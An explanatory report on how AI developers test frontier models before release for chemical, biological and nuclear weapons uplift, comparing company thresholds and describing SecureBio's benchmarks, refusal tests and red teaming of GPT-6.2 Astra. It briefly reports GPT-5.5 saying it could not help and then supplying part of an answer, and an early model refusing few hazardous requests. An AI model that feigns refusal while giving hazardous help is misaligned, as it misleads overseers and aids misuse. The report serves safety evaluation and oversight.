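# Testing AI Models Before Release for Their Effect on Nuclear and Biological Weapons Risk

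## What does it mean to test an AI model for its effect on nuclear and biological weapons?

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test their most capable new models before release to find out whether the models could help someone make, spread or use a weapon of mass destruction. Developers' policies usually group these weapons as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN). A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The tests range from question sets that software marks to experiments in which volunteers attempt practical tasks with and without a model. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model as it is or add stronger safeguards first.

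The Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI companies, describes the usual procedure in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. It starts with a threat model, which is an account, developed with specialists, of how a particular harm could occur. Testers choose tests relevant to that account, run them, and judge what the results imply about risk. That last step takes considerable expert judgment, because a score on a biology test doesn't correspond to a fixed level of risk to the public.

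### What counts as a new feature

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) calls for testing every frontier model (one at the leading edge of ability) that the company plans to release. It also covers agents, which are systems that carry out long series of actions by themselves, if they substantially extend what AI can do, even when only OpenAI's own staff use them. Significant changes to an existing model also call for testing, such as letting customers train it further or publishing its parameters. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026.

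These changes alter the risk in different ways. A new model may have more knowledge or reason better. With tools and autonomy, a model can also do work that a question-answering chatbot would leave to its user, such as running specialised scientific software that the user could never have operated alone. Some tests now measure autonomy directly. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, the biosecurity researcher Turner (2026) describes one by an outside group, Sequitur Research, which measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own, using harmless stand-in organisms.

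General scores are a poor guide to which features need thorough testing. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a new ability to help with hands-on laboratory work could justify such testing even in a model that otherwise trails the leaders, while a longer memory for text might justify none, even if it is commercially useful.

Trusted access gives vetted users, such as biologists, a version of the model with the same knowledge but fewer restrictions, because ordinary safeguards can block legitimate research. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes one such programme, announced in May 2026, for trusted developers of biodefence tools. Evaluators cannot assume that reassuring results for the public version also apply to a version that refuses fewer requests. Yet they have given trusted access programmes less consistent attention than standard releases, according to GovAI's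 *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*.

Publishing a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, is the most open form of release. Anyone can then download the model, run it without the developer monitoring its use, and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Reflection AI published the weights of Beam, a model with about 500 billion parameters, in November 2026. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes assessments for biological and chemical weapons. For this kind of release, OpenAI's framework calls for testers to retrain the model as an adversary might before measuring what it can do.

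### Barriers and incentives

A new feature could raise the risk from these weapons by lowering a practical barrier or changing an incentive. A practical barrier is anything that stops someone who wants a weapon from getting or using it: a lack of knowledge, skill, materials, money or secrecy. An incentive is a reason for a state or group to want, keep or use a weapon.

Suppose a person with no scientific training already wants to make a biological weapon, but would normally give up after repeated failures. If a model's patient help keeps that person trying, the model has lowered a barrier, even though it didn't create the intent.

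A government with the money and engineers for a nuclear programme might never have wanted one. If it became convinced that a rival's new AI system would give the rival a decisive military advantage, it might start to want a bomb for protection. That belief would have changed the government's incentives without anyone asking a model about weapons, so a safeguard would have had no dangerous question to refuse.

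AI can also reduce the incentive to attack. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats attribution, or identifying who carried out a biological attack, as a form of deterrence. On that view, an AI tool that helped investigators trace attackers would help deter attacks, but a test of the tool's biological knowledge would not measure this benefit.

The standard assessments examine the barriers to obtaining a weapon by measuring what a model can do, or what people can do with its help. The assumption is that somebody wants the weapon.

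### Uplift, baselines and thresholds

The central measure in this work is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other available tools. Those other tools, usually internet search without an AI model, are called the baseline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes uplift studies this way and adds that researchers often have to use harmless substitute tasks, because a study of real weapons work could itself break national security law or an arms treaty.

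The choice of baseline can determine the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 novices in 100 complete a task with a new model, 25 with internet search and an older model, and 10 with internet search alone. The new model's uplift is 20 percentage points over search alone, but only 5 points over search with the older model. The smaller figure measures how much this release adds, but a series of releases that each add 5 points would look harmless one at a time while the total climbed. Bengio and colleagues give the same warning about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. OpenAI avoids the problem in its biological threshold by fixing the baseline at the tools available in 2021.

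A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which a developer says a model needs stronger safeguards. Developers word their thresholds differently, and the wording matters, but all of them require the safeguards to be in place before release if testing indicates that a model has reached the threshold or cannot rule that out. Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result just before launch.

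Those safeguards are either model-level, meaning refusals that the developer trains into the model, or system-level, meaning separate filters that check what goes in and what comes out. Testers often use a special version of the model that hardly ever refuses, to see what someone who had defeated both kinds of safeguard could do with it. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

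A recent case shows why evaluators test a model's own refusals separately from the filters around it. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the independent evaluator SecureBio describes switching off the filters on an early version of the model and giving it a set of hazardous biology requests. The model refused 2.1% of them, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused them all. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. With the filters on, the requests were blocked in every version, so an ordinary user would not have noticed the gap. It mattered because a developer may turn the filters off for trusted users, and an attacker may find a way past them, leaving only the model's own refusals.

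### Dangerous knowledge and the likelihood of an attack

Whether a model has dangerous knowledge is a separate question from whether it makes an attack more likely, and the evidence for dangerous knowledge is much stronger. On a virology test that SecureBio ran, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, against a baseline of 21.6% for human experts. The score excludes questions the model refused, so it measures what the model can answer rather than what a member of the public could get from it.

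A model makes an attack more likely only if someone wants to carry one out, gets past the safeguards, and receives help that a search engine would not have given. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues stress this comparison with existing technology in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*. The person must also understand the help well enough to act on it, obtain the materials, do the physical work and escape detection. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which testers score models, covers a small part of this. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that benchmarks look at isolated tasks and ignore outside obstacles such as restricted access to hazardous materials. Turner's (2026) review, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, is mainly about the gap between benchmark scores and an estimate of real-world risk.

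A made-up example shows how much the missing parts can matter. Suppose someone attempting a project, which needs all three of the following, has a 50% chance of managing the planning, a 50% chance of managing the laboratory work and a 1% chance of getting a controlled material. If those chances are independent, the overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.25%. A model that raised the chance of managing the planning to 100% would double the overall chance to 0.5%.

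Whether that increase is large depends on how many people try. With two attempts in a decade, it makes almost no difference. With a thousand attempts, the expected number of successes rises from 2.5 to 5. The number of attempts depends on people's incentives, which testing the model doesn't measure. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges this limit. It suggests combining uplift data with the number of potential actors, their likelihood of pursuing harmful goals and their chance of success in real conditions, but says the field has no agreed method for doing so.

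Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether current evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk. An uplift study can overestimate it by giving participants a defined goal, and often a laboratory and materials, all of which a real attacker would have to find. But most evaluations examine one model at a time, which may underestimate the risk because a real attacker could combine several. Bengio and colleagues also describe an ongoing dispute over whether AI mainly makes existing experts more efficient or mainly makes the work possible for novices, people with little or no training in the relevant science. An experiment on novices cannot show how much the same model would help an expert.

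### Why nuclear and biological weapons differ

How much a model's knowledge matters depends on what else stands in the way, and here nuclear and biological weapons are far apart.

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, the kinds of uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. This material is scarce, governments guard it closely, and producing it takes large industrial facilities that are expensive and hard to hide. Even a perfect explanation of the physics would not remove these obstacles. OpenAI gave similar reasons in April 2025, when it moved nuclear and radiological risk out of the categories it tracks for each major release and into a category for further research. It noted that basic information about weapon design is public, but the expertise needed to build a working weapon is extensive and classified. This secrecy also limits testing, because nobody can fully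 study a model's effect on nuclear weapons risk outside a classified setting.

Biological weapons depend more on knowledge and laboratory skill than nuclear weapons do. The physical obstacles are lower because much of the relevant science and equipment also serves medicine and ordinary research. Still, Bengio and colleagues cite experts who argue that getting equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures remain serious challenges for novices. Much of the difficulty lies in tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and which is hard to pass on in writing. A model that could supply some of that knowledge would remove an important obstacle. Pannu and colleagues want evaluators to put pandemic risks first because a disease that spreads from person to person can do harm far beyond the place where someone releases it.

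Tests of whether an AI model lowers the barriers to building a weapon are more relevant to biological weapons than to nuclear ones. For biological weapons, a plausible worry is that a small group could build one with a model's help, and these tests address that directly. States are the most likely builders of nuclear weapons, and a wealthy state can overcome most of the barriers if it decides to. More of the nuclear risk probably lies in that decision, which the tests leave out.

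### Why the testing comes before release

After a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. A hosting site can delete its copy, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues note that determined users can still find copies elsewhere and that the developer cannot make anyone install a fix. If testers find a dangerous ability a week after release, it is too late to contain it.

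Mistakes are easier to correct when a model runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can add filters, restrict accounts or withdraw the model. The Frontier Model Forum considers this reversibility a reason for flexibility, but cautions that it helps much less with sudden, severe harms than with those that build up gradually. Waiting until release to test can also be too late because a sophisticated adversary might steal the weights during training.

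Testers have little time. According to the Frontier Model Forum, automated comparisons take days, and closer examination of a model near a threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, sent preliminary findings on October 30, got updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model four days later. A schedule like this leaves time for benchmarks and expert probing but not for a large experiment with human participants. The Forum suggests running such experiments periodically, to gauge the general state of the technology, instead of once per model.

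### Who does the testing, and how the practice grew

Developers do most of the testing, usually through teams separate from those that build the models. Outside evaluators such as SecureBio also test models. They have no product to launch, but they depend on the developer for access. Governments test models too, and can draw on classified knowledge that private evaluators lack. GovAI explains that European Union law requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate biological risks.

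In autumn 2023, the UK founded its AI Safety Institute to evaluate leading models, and a US executive order directed federal agencies to develop evaluations for hazards that included biological ones, according to Pannu and colleagues. In December, OpenAI published its first framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The US government's own institute reached testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. A new administration revoked the executive order in January 2025 but kept the institute. Bengio and colleagues report that later that year OpenAI and Anthropic each released a model under stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that it would help novices make biological weapons, and that a Google DeepMind model set off that company's early warning for chemical and biological risk. In May 2026 the US institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and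 Innovation, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* adds that developers may hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed. That September, six US companies signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. By November the US centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

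## Where do developers draw the line for biological and nuclear risk?

Each developer writes its own capability thresholds and publishes them in a safety policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is in its ninth version, numbered 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026. OpenAI's thresholds come from its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which the company was rewriting by August 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, repeats the thresholds almost word for word. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 on April 17, 2026.

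Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is in its second version. Meta was already applying the updated framework when it launched the model Muse Spark in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* is undated, but its threshold was in force by May 2025, when the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* included it in a comparison of company policies.

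| Developer and date | Who gets the help | Compared with what | Weapons covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with basic technical training; separately, a well-funded team that lacks a world-leading specialist | No baseline given for basic training; the best AI models of 2023 for the team | Chemical, biological |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices; separately, experts making something new, or a model working alone | Tools available in 2021, for novices | Chemical, biological |
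| Google, April 2026 | People or groups with low to medium resources | No generative AI | All four CBRN types |
| Meta, in use by April 2026 | Low- and high-skilled actors, including states | Other public tools, in the 2025 version | Chemical, biological |
| Amazon, undated | Non-specialists | Other public research and tools | All four CBRN types |

### Anthropic's two thresholds, clause by clause

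Anthropic has one threshold for known weapons and another for novel ones. A model reaches the known-weapons threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science or engineering degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and deploy it. The weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage.

To meet Anthropic's threshold, a model's help has to extend to deployment. The version in force in May 2025, which the Frontier Model Forum reproduces, used the wording "obtaining, producing, or deploying", so on a literal reading help with just one of those steps could have been enough. The damage also has to be catastrophic. Anthropic uses that word in its plain meaning and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, so a crude weapon that killed a few people would presumably fall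 short.

The 2025 version also required testers to compare what attackers could do with the model against what they could do with the online resources of 2023, assuming the attackers had funding and up to a year but no specialised expertise at the start. The current known-weapons threshold includes none of these details, so a tester working from its wording alone would have to choose a baseline.

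A model reaches Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold if it could replace a world-leading specialist on a team developing a weapon with potential consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse. Anthropic assumes the team has millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. Without AI help, or with only the best models of 2023, the team would have to recruit one of a small number of these specialists ("hundreds", according to a footnote) to take the project from design to deployment.

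This wording depends on the factual claim that a shortage of top specialists is currently the main barrier to developing such weapons. If the main barrier were something else, such as hands-on laboratory skill, a model could lower it without replacing any specialist, and so without crossing the threshold.

Anthropic adopted this version on May 26, 2026. The February 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to build and deploy weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did. In its log of updates, Anthropic (2026) says only that the new wording is meant "to better track the threat model of concern", and doesn't explain what was wrong with the old wording.

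The revision lowered the level of destruction required. A weapon about as destructive as COVID-19 now counts, whereas before it had to be much worse. But the revision also raised the level of help required, because the model now has to replace a specialist. Suppose a model cut a funded team's work from three years to one, but the team still needed its world-class expert. That could have counted as significant help in February, but it would not meet the wording adopted in May.

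### Who, compared with what, and how much harm

Every threshold involves choices like these, so two companies could test the same model, agree on what it can do and still disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold.

A model could help a trained microbiologist with modest funds a good deal in making a known agent, but be little use to a beginner. Only some developers' thresholds could cover such a model. Amazon's doesn't, because it concerns non-specialists. OpenAI's High threshold covers help to novices making known threats, and its Critical threshold covers help to experts developing highly dangerous new ones, or a model that can do the whole job without human intervention, so neither applies. Neither of Anthropic's thresholds applies either. Google's could, because it classes people by their resources instead of their training. Meta's might as well, because its threat scenarios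 include highly skilled actors.

The baseline matters just as much. OpenAI's 2021 baseline predates the first widely used chatbots, while Anthropic's 2023 baseline for novel weapons comes after them. Amazon compares its model with publicly available research and tools, such as internet search. The wording leaves open whether "tools" includes rival AI models. If it does, a competitor's release would shrink the measured uplift of Amazon's next model without making anyone safer. The Frontier Model Forum sees the appeal of a fixed year for this reason, but warns that it may become too rigid as the world changes, and treats the right baseline as an open question.

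Google sets its threshold against a baseline of a world without generative AI. When it later decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, however, it may take into account that another public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards. A company can therefore use a strict baseline for its threshold and a more lenient one for its release decision.

The policies also differ on how much harm they require. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers events that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's legal document uses much lower thresholds of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Amazon's threshold sets no minimum and covers any CBRN weapon that a non-specialist could "reliably produce and deploy".

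Google's main threshold, which it calls a critical capability level, covers help that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so estimating it requires some idea of how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed. A capability test cannot measure either. Google assesses the harm in what it calls reference scenarios, which might include these numbers, but its framework does not describe the scenarios or quantify "severe".

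In April 2026 Google added a lower level, for a material risk of attacks whose harm would be "significant but not severe". In July, Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reported that Helen King, a Google DeepMind vice president, had said the company's models had not reached the critical level.

### Agreement on novices

Instead of capability thresholds, companies could have set a maximum probability of disaster or a limit on the computing power used in training. The Frontier Model Forum regards capability thresholds as a compromise, because a model's abilities are easier to measure than the probability of a disaster and indicate risk better than computing power does.

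The Forum compared the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2025 and found that their thresholds for biological risk differed only slightly. A model crosses the line if it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources.

The six companies did not arrive at the same line independently. They belong to the Forum, which held expert discussions on the subject, and they read one another's policies. OpenAI, for example, acknowledges that Meta's earlier framework partly informed its criteria for deciding which risks to track. The companies' agreement is therefore better evidence that the industry can accept this line than that novices are the people most worth worrying about.

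The Forum says there is full consensus only on low-skilled actors. Several policies had a further threshold for experts, but mostly for experts making something new. Of the thresholds the Forum lists, Microsoft's lowest comes closest to the microbiologist's case, because a model reaches it by giving "some assistance" to someone with a relevant PhD who is developing a known threat. The other policies leave a significant gap here, because it is still disputed whether AI mainly helps existing experts or mainly creates new ones. A model that can guide a novice through the work would probably help an expert too, but one that helps only experts could stay below a novice threshold indefinitely.

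The Forum also cautions that information alone may not make a novice dangerous, since the person would still need a laboratory and materials. It therefore recommends treating the consensus threshold mainly as a signal to investigate further or add safeguards. On that reading, a developer that acts when a model crosses the threshold is taking a precaution, because the crossing does not show that the model makes an attack likely.

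### Where nuclear weapons fit

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (June 2025) listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats together among the domains on which consensus was emerging. Current policies show less agreement, since Google and Amazon have thresholds for all four types, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have them only for chemical and biological weapons.

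OpenAI has explained its decision most fully. Its first framework, in December 2023, tracked all four types. When OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risk into its research category in April 2025, it cited physical barriers and secrecy, and it repeated this reasoning in May 2026. Under that category, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government if a model enabled someone to create a radiological threat, or significantly sped up the development of a nuclear one "while remaining undetected". In the meantime, it trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about building weapons and tests whether they do.

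In its "Biological and Chemical" category, OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because biological threats are potentially more severe. It uses the biological results as the indicator for the whole category, so chemical weapons get less attention than the category's name implies.

In 2025, Anthropic's thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic dropped nuclear and radiological weapons when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It gave no reason in the policy's change log, describing the new version only as "a comprehensive rewrite". Nuclear work could still come under another of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI that automates research in fields, such as weapons development, where rapid progress could upset the global balance of power. But Anthropic's evaluations for that threshold currently cover only the automation of AI research.

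Meta lists three areas of catastrophic risk: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control over AI. In its introduction to the framework, Meta says that other possible catastrophes need more research before it can measure them, but doesn't explain why nuclear weapons are not among the three.

A policy that includes nuclear weapons may still rarely apply to them in practice. A model crosses Amazon's threshold only if it enables a non-specialist to reliably produce and deploy a weapon, but instructions can't provide fissile material. Google's threshold covers only people or groups with low to medium resources, which excludes wealthy states. It's hard to imagine a chatbot crossing either threshold on nuclear grounds, whatever information it provided.

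Anthropic has since abandoned the wording best suited to nuclear weapons. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could substantially improve the CBRN development capabilities of "moderately resourced state programs", for instance by accelerating existing processes. That description would have covered a government with engineers and a stalled enrichment programme. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the threshold with one that mentioned neither states nor nuclear weapons.

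### Is the wording too vague to test?

All these thresholds depend on a word such as "significantly", "meaningful", "material" or "substantially", which none of the companies quantifies. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 edition, points out that OpenAI's novice threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them.

OpenAI's 2026 legal document is slightly more specific. Its examples for the novice threshold describe help that resembles direct contact with an expert, that a non-specialist would struggle to find online, and that leads to successful troubleshooting. The examples don't specify how many people would have to succeed because of that help. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that developers still have to judge for themselves what is "significant", and that this makes it difficult to compare companies' findings.

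Anthropic replies that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Its experience gives this some support. The company's original 2023 policy relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024 it switched to requiring an argument, based on all the evidence, that a model was far enough from the threshold. It had found that its most accurate tests changed too often to specify beforehand, and it judged that predefined tests might miss emerging risks or indicate danger too early. It also dropped a rule requiring a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold, because the science could not support such a precise figure.

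Precise thresholds can be hard to use. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes numbers, such as a doubling in the rate of AI progress, but the company had to revise it in April 2026 and again in July. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Still, the reply answers only part of the objection. Anthropic has good reasons not to commit itself to particular tests, which go out of date. But a developer could leave the choice of tests open and still state what proportion of novices would have to succeed, or how much more often they would have to succeed than with the baseline tools. Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold similarly includes rough figures for the team's budget and the number of specialists. No developer has given such figures for novices, the focus of most testing.

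OpenAI partly addresses the vague wording of its thresholds by deciding in advance what score on its automated tests would indicate that a model may have reached one, although its framework doesn't list the scores. An internal committee then weighs the rest of the evidence. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because it could not rule that out. This makes vague wording less dangerous, since doubtful cases get the stronger safeguards, but it is less helpful to an outsider who wants to check a finding that a model is safely below the threshold.

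How much this matters depends partly on whether a developer would be able to correct a mistake after release. According to the same commentary on OpenAI's framework, biological misuse is relatively low-stakes for models that a company can withdraw, because small incidents would probably come to light before large ones. That expectation is reasonable for many kinds of misuse, but it is risky for a disease that spreads from person to person, because the first incident could be a large one.

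The remaining difficulty is who interprets the wording. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April 2026 update, the new lower level is an improvement, but the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment, and would like third parties to decide whether a developer's safety argument is adequate. Its current policy leaves that decision to its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy.

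## What can tests of the model alone show about biological risk?

Most of the evidence that developers compare with their thresholds comes from tests without human volunteers. Evaluators give a model questions or tasks and mark what it produces. Knowledge benchmarks consist of hard questions. In an agent task, evaluators give the model a goal and software tools and let it work on its own. Refusal tests measure how often the model refuses dangerous requests. In red teaming, specialists question the model at length to try to get harmful help from it.

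SecureBio used all of these methods on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and published a summary on December 2, 2026. The model had about as much relevant biology knowledge as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, so a knowledge benchmark alone would not have revealed that the early version failed to refuse hazardous requests.

### The versions SecureBio tested

SecureBio had less than three weeks, from October 26 to November 13, to test several versions of the model. The versions shared an underlying model and differed only in their safeguards. One of them, known as "railfree", had no trained refusals for biology and no filters, and OpenAI has not released it.

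| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Trained refusals | Filters | Requests refused on one high-risk benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, filters off | Yes | Off | 2.1% |
| Updated version, filters off | Yes | Off | 100% |
| Railfree | No | Off | 0% |
| Three versions with public safeguards | Yes | On | 100% |

A test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Results from the railfree version best indicate what an attacker could get after defeating every safeguard, while results from the versions with public safeguards indicate what an ordinary user would get.

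### What a score of 61% means

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory work with viruses, some with images. Many are about working out why an experiment has failed. SecureBio said in April 2026, when it assessed OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5, that the questions cover methods that could serve both legitimate research and misuse but leave out overtly hazardous material.

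The test's multiple-response format counts an answer only if it selects every correct option, so small differences in knowledge become large differences in score. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of about 61%, against the expert baseline of 21.6%, therefore doesn't make it three times as good as a human virologist. As an invented example, suppose each question contains five statements to judge true or false. Someone who judges 74% of statements correctly would get all five right about 22% of the time (0.74⁵), while someone who judges 90% correctly would do so about 59% of the time.

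The human score is also less certain than the model's, because SecureBio runs a model through the full test at least ten times, whereas experts often answer only some of the questions. But the gap between the scores is far too wide for that to explain it. The model also doesn't seem to be exploiting clues in the way the questions are written, since it also scored about 61% on an updated version that SecureBio designed to resist such shortcuts.

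SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the score because it wants to measure a model's knowledge separately from its tendency to refuse. Suppose a model refuses 40 out of 100 questions and gets 36 of the other 60 right. Counting refusals as wrong answers would give it a score of 36%. Leaving them out gives 60%, which is closer to what someone could extract after getting past the refusals. If refusals counted as wrong answers, a developer could make a model look less knowledgeable by training it to refuse more.

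The correction can distort the score, because a model may refuse questions that are harder or easier than the rest. On SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers pathogens of particular concern, GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90%. The corrected score for Opus 4 is therefore based on fewer than one in ten questions. Refusals seem to have mattered much less for GPT-6.2 Astra on the virology test, where four pre-release versions all scored between about 59% and 62%.

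The new model scored roughly three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on virology and slightly higher on the human pathogen test. It scored lower on a test of general molecular biology methods and on World-Class Biology, which covers knowledge that only a few specialists have. SecureBio describes the changes overall as mixed, with no distinct jump in ability.

A high score on these benchmarks is good evidence that a model has specialist knowledge and can apply it to a problem that someone else has described clearly. A beginner in a lab has to notice the problem, describe it and recognise a bad answer. This process can fail even when the model is knowledgeable. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that models frequently gave novices incorrect advice in a 2025 laboratory trial.

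### Tasks for the model as an agent

Agent benchmarks come closer to real work because the model has to complete many steps, write and run code, and recover from its own mistakes. On one of them, ReproBAIT, an agent must rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers that describe it. The railfree version of GPT-6.2 Astra reached between 77.9% and 106.6% of the published performance, depending on the task.

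An agent that can rebuild specialised software can probably also run it for someone who couldn't, so this result is evidence about a barrier that question sets miss. Agents can also fail for reasons unrelated to biology. On an earlier suite of tasks combining biology and programming, GPT-5.5 beat the median human expert, but SecureBio noticed it making elementary coding errors, such as bad indentation. A low score on an agent task may therefore reflect a fault that the next release fixes.

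Each of these tasks produces a computer file. The tasks can show that a model no longer needs a skilled person for the computational part of a project, but someone still has to do the physical part.

OpenAI has been trying out tests of a different ability, contributing to new science. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, has separate sections for the evaluations behind OpenAI's High and Critical biological thresholds. The Critical threshold partly concerns helping experts make something new, and questions with known answers are poorly suited to measuring that.

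Bio-Probe, one of the exploratory tests Turner describes in the system card, measures whether a model can predict the outcome of an experiment. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model reads the background and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supported it. Because the results were unpublished, the model can't have memorised them, but the sample is small. If each result counted as one yes-or-no prediction, random guessing would get at least 14 of the 21 right about 9% of the time.

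EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology. OpenAI grades each method's accuracy and novelty separately, since a method may have only one of the two. OpenAI treats such inventiveness as a safety matter because scientific creativity could open routes to a threat that nobody has anticipated. That's plausible, but the same creativity would help with vaccines, so a high score would be weak evidence that a model could help with weapons in particular.

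### Refusal tests

SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark contains 542 prompts, some that a model should refuse and others that it should answer. The second group matters because a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe but be useless to biologists. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that OpenAI's model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. The best performers, which combine trained refusals with filters, refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts.

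The fault in the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra showed up on a different benchmark, a set of high-risk agent tasks that a well-protected model should refuse. The model's refusal rate had changed far more than its ability. The railfree version scored 69.8% on the same tasks, slightly below the 72.8% SecureBio recorded for the railfree version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had the preliminary findings by October 30, and the updated version, which refused every request, was ready a week later.

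This was the most useful result of the assessment because it identified a fault in a specific safeguard early enough for OpenAI to fix it before launch. The 100% result after the fix is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from the same benchmark that exposed the fault. A model can learn to refuse one family of requests and still help with another, so a fresh set of requests would test the repair better.

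Counting refusals can also overstate how safe a model is. In April, GPT-5.5 sometimes said that it couldn't help and then supplied part of the answer. A simple count would include these responses as refusals even though the user received some help. Prompts written in advance also can't represent a person who keeps trying new approaches. SecureBio did not systematically test GPT-5.5 against jailbreaking, meaning deliberate attempts to get past safeguards, and said it was uncertain whether the safeguards would withstand a highly motivated user. A refusal rate measured before launch may also no longer apply if the developer later adjusts the model.

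### Experts in conversation with the model

Red teaming can reveal things that a marking scheme would miss. Three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours talking with two early versions of GPT-5.5. The model tended to discuss sensitive topics at a conceptual level but withhold practical detail. SecureBio judged that this probably limits how much the model helps novices, but that experienced people might still benefit from high-level direction because they can work out the practical steps themselves.

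The scientists also gave the model a research aim and a set of samples, and asked what experiments to do. Its plan largely matched a real study that was still unpublished. This shows the model's competence more directly than any multiple-choice score could. But it is one striking example, chosen by the people who ran the conversation, and other experts might have asked different questions and been less impressed. The scientists also couldn't find the limits of the model's knowledge in subjects it refused to discuss.

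For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI removed that obstacle by giving the railfree version to two leading experts in pandemic science in a secure setting. It asked them to use short, open-ended prompts, as an adversary without specialist knowledge might when first looking for ideas. They concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation", according to the system card, which Turner quotes. The model struggled to combine known concepts into anything creative or new.

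The verdict is reassuring about the situation the experts were imitating. It is weaker evidence about a specialist who uses the model to develop an existing idea, because the instructions did not allow the experts to direct the model in that way. OpenAI called the exercise a pilot, and two participants are too few for it to count as more than that.

### What happens at the laboratory bench

None of these tests involves a laboratory, an obvious limitation that evaluators have partly addressed by simulating one. Sequitur Research, an outside group, ran GPT-6.2 Astra through a simulated laboratory project that would take weeks of real work. The model had to design experiments, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from errors and interpret the data, with no guidance once a run had started. The simulation assumed a well-equipped, advanced facility, which few novices could get into. OpenAI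 also hasn't yet set a threshold for a concerning result, so no score on this test could trigger stronger safeguards by itself.

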